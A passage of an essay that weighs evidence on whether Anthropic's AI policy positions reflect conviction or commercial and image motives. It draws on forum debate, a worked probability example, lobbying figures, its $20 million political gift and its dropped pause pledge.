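One reader reduced the post to two possibilities, that Anthropic's leaders were still pursuing the company's mission or that they were misleading employees into believing so. Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, replied that he thought it "extremely implausible" that the leaders were coordinating to deceive their staff. One of his reasons was that Anthropic employs many people who had left OpenAI in protest over that kind of behavior, which would make such a conspiracy very hard to keep up.

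He found a duller explanation more likely. In his view, the leaders mean well but have some wrong or biased beliefs, and they report things selectively in ways that don't feel like lying. He also thought that employees who care less about the mission act without enough supervision, and that some things get dropped in a big organization. Samin replied that this list was closer to his own view than the reader's version had been. The Anthropic employee and Samin, the company's harshest documented critic, therefore agreed on more than the word "untrustworthy" suggests.

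Thomas owns Anthropic shares, which gives him a financial interest in its success, though he has made a legally binding pledge to give half of them to charity. He has also published facts that embarrass the company. He paid Delaware $60 for Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and pointed out a newer clause that may stop the directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust from making some decisions alone, perhaps including firing the chief executive.

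Other readers doubted that trust was the right subject. One asked what "untrustworthy" meant, and whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or a fixed standard. He advised people to use the post as a collection of links and ignore most of the story around them. He disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares and that he was friends with people Samin had criticized before.

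Another, a safety researcher, thought many employees did trust the leaders too much, but he worried more that those leaders were much less afraid than he was of AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. If the evidence of danger was ambiguous, he expected them to go ahead where he would stop, and he added that this had nothing to do with honesty. He is right to separate honesty from judgment about risk, since Amodei could mean every word and still be wrong about the risk.

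### Five explanations

Critics and defenders have offered at least five explanations of Anthropic's policy positions, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Conviction | The same position in private as in public, including on rules that would cost Anthropic something |
| Pressure from staff | Better positions on issues that employees follow closely than on obscure ones |
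| Advantage over competitors | Support for rules that Anthropic already meets and its rivals don't |
| Investors' interests | Opposition to rules that burden Amazon or Google, even where Anthropic has little at stake |
| Different messages to different audiences | Weaker positions in drafts and private meetings than in essays |

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 fits nearly all of these explanations of its motives, so it is poor evidence for any one of them, including that Anthropic acted out of conviction. The endorsement was popular with people who care about safety, and the bill required little of Anthropic and more of xAI.

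Some of Anthropic's other positions are more useful for telling its possible motives apart. Commercial advantage does not easily explain the 2026 proposals, because a government with the power to block dangerous models would use it first on the company with the most dangerous one, and in June 2026 the government decided that company was Anthropic.

The theory about investors rests mainly on the customer checks in SB 1047, which would have affected Amazon's cloud business and barely affected Anthropic's own. But those checks were still in the bill when Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, which a company acting for Amazon would not have done. According to Thomas, neither Amazon nor Google holds voting shares in Anthropic. Investors don't need votes to have influence, though. In his leaked memo about money from the Gulf, Amodei wrote that the prospect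 of future investment could give investors "some soft power".

Staff pressure could plausibly have influenced Anthropic's positions, but this is hard to test from outside. The researcher who worried about the leaders' judgment also thought that most safety-minded employees were too busy with their jobs to form confident views on state bills. If so, staff pressure should affect Anthropic's position on a famous bill like SB 1047 but not on an obscure clause in a draft. That seems roughly consistent with what happened.

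The best evidence that Anthropic gave different audiences different messages appeared in October 2026, long after Samin's post, when the company recommended one thing to California and another to Congress about state courts' power to block risky AI. Both texts became public, so the evidence doesn't depend on an unnamed source. A draft meant to win votes in Congress will naturally be weaker than a statement of ideals, which was roughly Anthropic's defense. Samin's own example was the August 2024 letter, which he said let the company tell its staff that it had backed SB 1047 and tell Amazon that it hadn't. He gave no evidence that Anthropic had told Amazon this.

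These explanations can all be partly true, and the way Anthropic pays its employees makes it unusually hard to separate conviction from commercial interest. Thomas wrote that the company matches employees' gifts of shares to charity, and that for relatively early employees the match is three to one on up to half of their shares. An employee who wants to fund AI safety work therefore has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to become very valuable, and perhaps to soften a policy position that might hinder that. Safety organizations that hope to receive some of this money also have a reason to hold back criticism of the company.

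### What an endorsement proves

Samin asked Anthropic employees how likely they would be to see all his evidence if their leaders mostly wanted to win the AI race, and how likely if the company were honest about itself. This is the right comparison, and invented numbers show how it works.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere about safety or driven by its image. The company then endorses a mild safety bill, which 90 out of 100 sincere companies and 60 out of 100 image-driven ones would do. With equal numbers of each kind, 90 of every 150 endorsers would be sincere, so the observer's estimate that the company is sincere should rise from 50% to 60%.

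Suppose sincere companies would make a larger sacrifice only 70% of the time, and image-driven ones 10% of the time. Of the 80 companies that make it, 70 are sincere, so the observer's belief should rise to 87.5%. The larger sacrifice is much better evidence, even though fewer sincere companies make it, because the ratio between the two rates is 7 to 1 here and only 1.5 to 1 for the mild bill.

Observers who start with different opinions of the company end up in different places.

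| Belief in sincerity at the start | After it endorses the mild bill | After it declines to endorse it | After the costly act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 3% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 93% | 69% | 98% |

An observer who starts out 50% confident that the company is sincere becomes 60% confident after the endorsement, but would have dropped to 20% if the company had declined. When nearly every sincere company would support something, a refusal should change an observer's mind more than an endorsement does. So a critic who was furious about the August letter on SB 1047 but unmoved by the endorsement of SB 53 was not necessarily being unfair.

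A company's endorsement of an AI safety bill should make even a distrustful observer at least slightly more confident that the company is sincere. To treat the endorsement as a sign of bad faith, a critic would have to argue that companies driven by image endorse such bills more often than sincere ones do. That could be true of a bill written to protect the industry from something stricter, but critics who assume bad faith by default skip that argument.

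Anthropic's endorsements of several bills are also weaker evidence of its motives than they seem, because they aren't independent. If Anthropic supported SB 53 because it wanted to look responsible, that motive also explains much of its support for the Illinois law.

### The gift, the lobbying and the quarrel with Trump

One way to judge Anthropic's motives is to look for actions that an image-driven company would have avoided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a political group that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) compared the gift with the plans of Leading the Future, a fund with billionaire backers. The fund intended to spend $125 million that year, more than six times as much, to elect people who want lighter regulation.

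The gift was not a great financial sacrifice. Anthropic's yearly revenue is above SB 53's $500 million threshold, so the gift was less than 4% of it and probably much less. The political risk was more serious, because Anthropic took sides against a richer opponent and can't control how the candidates it helps will vote on rules for Anthropic. A company that only wanted to look good could have found something cheaper and safer to do. But the gift surely pleased the staff, and friendly legislators are useful to any company. If sincere companies would make such a gift twice as often as image-driven ones, which is a guess, an observer who initially saw a 50% chance that Anthropic was sincere should raise it to 67%.

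One forum critic went through Anthropic's announcement of the gift phrase by phrase. The company wanted "flexible regulation" that would keep America ahead in AI, and the critic took "flexible" to mean that nobody should bind Anthropic in advance to an expensive decision. This reading is harsh but possible, since Anthropic didn't ask for any binding rule of that kind in the passage. But the candidates' votes will matter more than the wording.

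Lobbying disclosures are less informative about Anthropic's motives. Axios reported that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. In the second quarter it outspent OpenAI, which set its own record at $1.2 million, but spent less than Microsoft ($2.69 million), Google ($3.57 million) and Meta ($5.99 million). The filings list amounts and subjects but not what the lobbyists asked for. Some of the subjects, such as Defense Department purchasing and AI in health care, look like ordinary business. Sincere and image-driven companies both lobby, so the total is weak evidence for either motive.

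Harm to a company shows that its positions are sincere only if the company foresaw the harm and accepted it. This weakens what at first seems the best evidence of the three, Anthropic's bad relations with the Trump administration. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and the H200 sales, and in June 2026 an export order forced it to switch off its best models. But the order was unprecedented and followed a report about a jailbreak, so it is hard to see it as a foreseeable result of Anthropic's opinions.

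The company's actions afterwards are more informative. In September, already knowing what the government could do to it, the company still called for binding rules and a slower industry. In October, though, it was circulating a draft that offered a Republican Congress the preemption many Republicans wanted. An observer can see both courage and accommodation in these actions.

### Rewarding good positions

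Some people in the safety community think Anthropic should get credit for good positions whatever its motives. They argue that a company can lose money, allies and goodwill in Washington by supporting regulation. If critics treat that company no better than one that fights every bill, it has less reason to support regulation again, and its rivals have less reason to start.

Praise can work even if Anthropic isn't sincere. If anything, it should work better on a company that cares mostly about its image, as long as it comes from people whose opinion the company values. These include safety researchers, because Anthropic recruits from among them. Rivals have also sometimes followed Anthropic. OpenAI joined it in praising the Illinois audit law and matched its promise on embedded evaluators, though by then OpenAI had its own reasons, including the attack on Hugging Face.

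One forum commenter applied the idea to the August 2024 letter. The commenter supported SB 1047, wished Anthropic had too, and suspected that conflicts of interest had played a part. But they still thought the letter deserved some praise for being better than OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's earlier statements.

Some of Anthropic's best-known advocates now work there. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, joined in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself and that he had shown the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Their arguments may still be right, but praise from outsiders is better evidence that a position deserves it.

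Critics reply that praise for small steps lowers what people expect. A company praised for endorsing SB 53 has little reason to ask lawmakers to restore the audits. Comparison with rivals lowers expectations further, because the more OpenAI or Meta resists regulation, the less Anthropic has to do to look good.

Both sides have a point, and the obvious way to satisfy them is to give credit in proportion to what Anthropic does. Support for the Illinois law should earn more credit than support for SB 53, and a clear letter more than an ambiguous one. Critics can also praise a position while naming what it lacks, as many of SB 53's supporters did. Anthropic has acted on specific complaints before. It removed the gag clauses after people exposed them and, within days of the criticism, promised to rewrite its draft bill. It is less clear what the company could do about being called untrustworthy.

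### Advocacy in place of restraint

The most troubling objection to giving Anthropic credit is that its donations and endorsements replaced something more valuable, its restraint in releasing models. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, giving up a chance to be first. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic began offering Claude more widely in early 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed.

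In February 2026 Anthropic made its $20 million gift and dropped its old pledge to pause. Critics can fairly describe this as replacing a promise about its own behavior with spending on other people's election campaigns.

Forum users argued about the exchange soon after the policy changed. One thought Anthropic obviously wanted real checks on AI developers, citing its support for regulation, political donations, trials of outside audits and opposition to moratoriums. The critic who had picked apart the gift announcement replied that in all these cases Anthropic still decided for itself whether to train the next model. The critic granted that opposing the moratoriums was "straightforwardly positive" but said it did nothing to stop a race that might kill everyone.

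Anthropic's argument that one company stopping by itself achieves little can justify giving up a pledge, but only if the company then campaigns for laws that would serve the same purpose. SB 53 and the Illinois law do not serve that purpose. Anthropic did not propose a federal law to slow development until the end of November 2026, nine months after it weakened its pledge.

How much that gap matters depends largely on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. A commenter on Samin's post suspected that this was the real disagreement between Anthropic's defenders and its accusers. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely can see a fairly responsible company that spends money on good causes, while those who think one is likely see a company speeding up the thing it warns about, which no donation can make up for.
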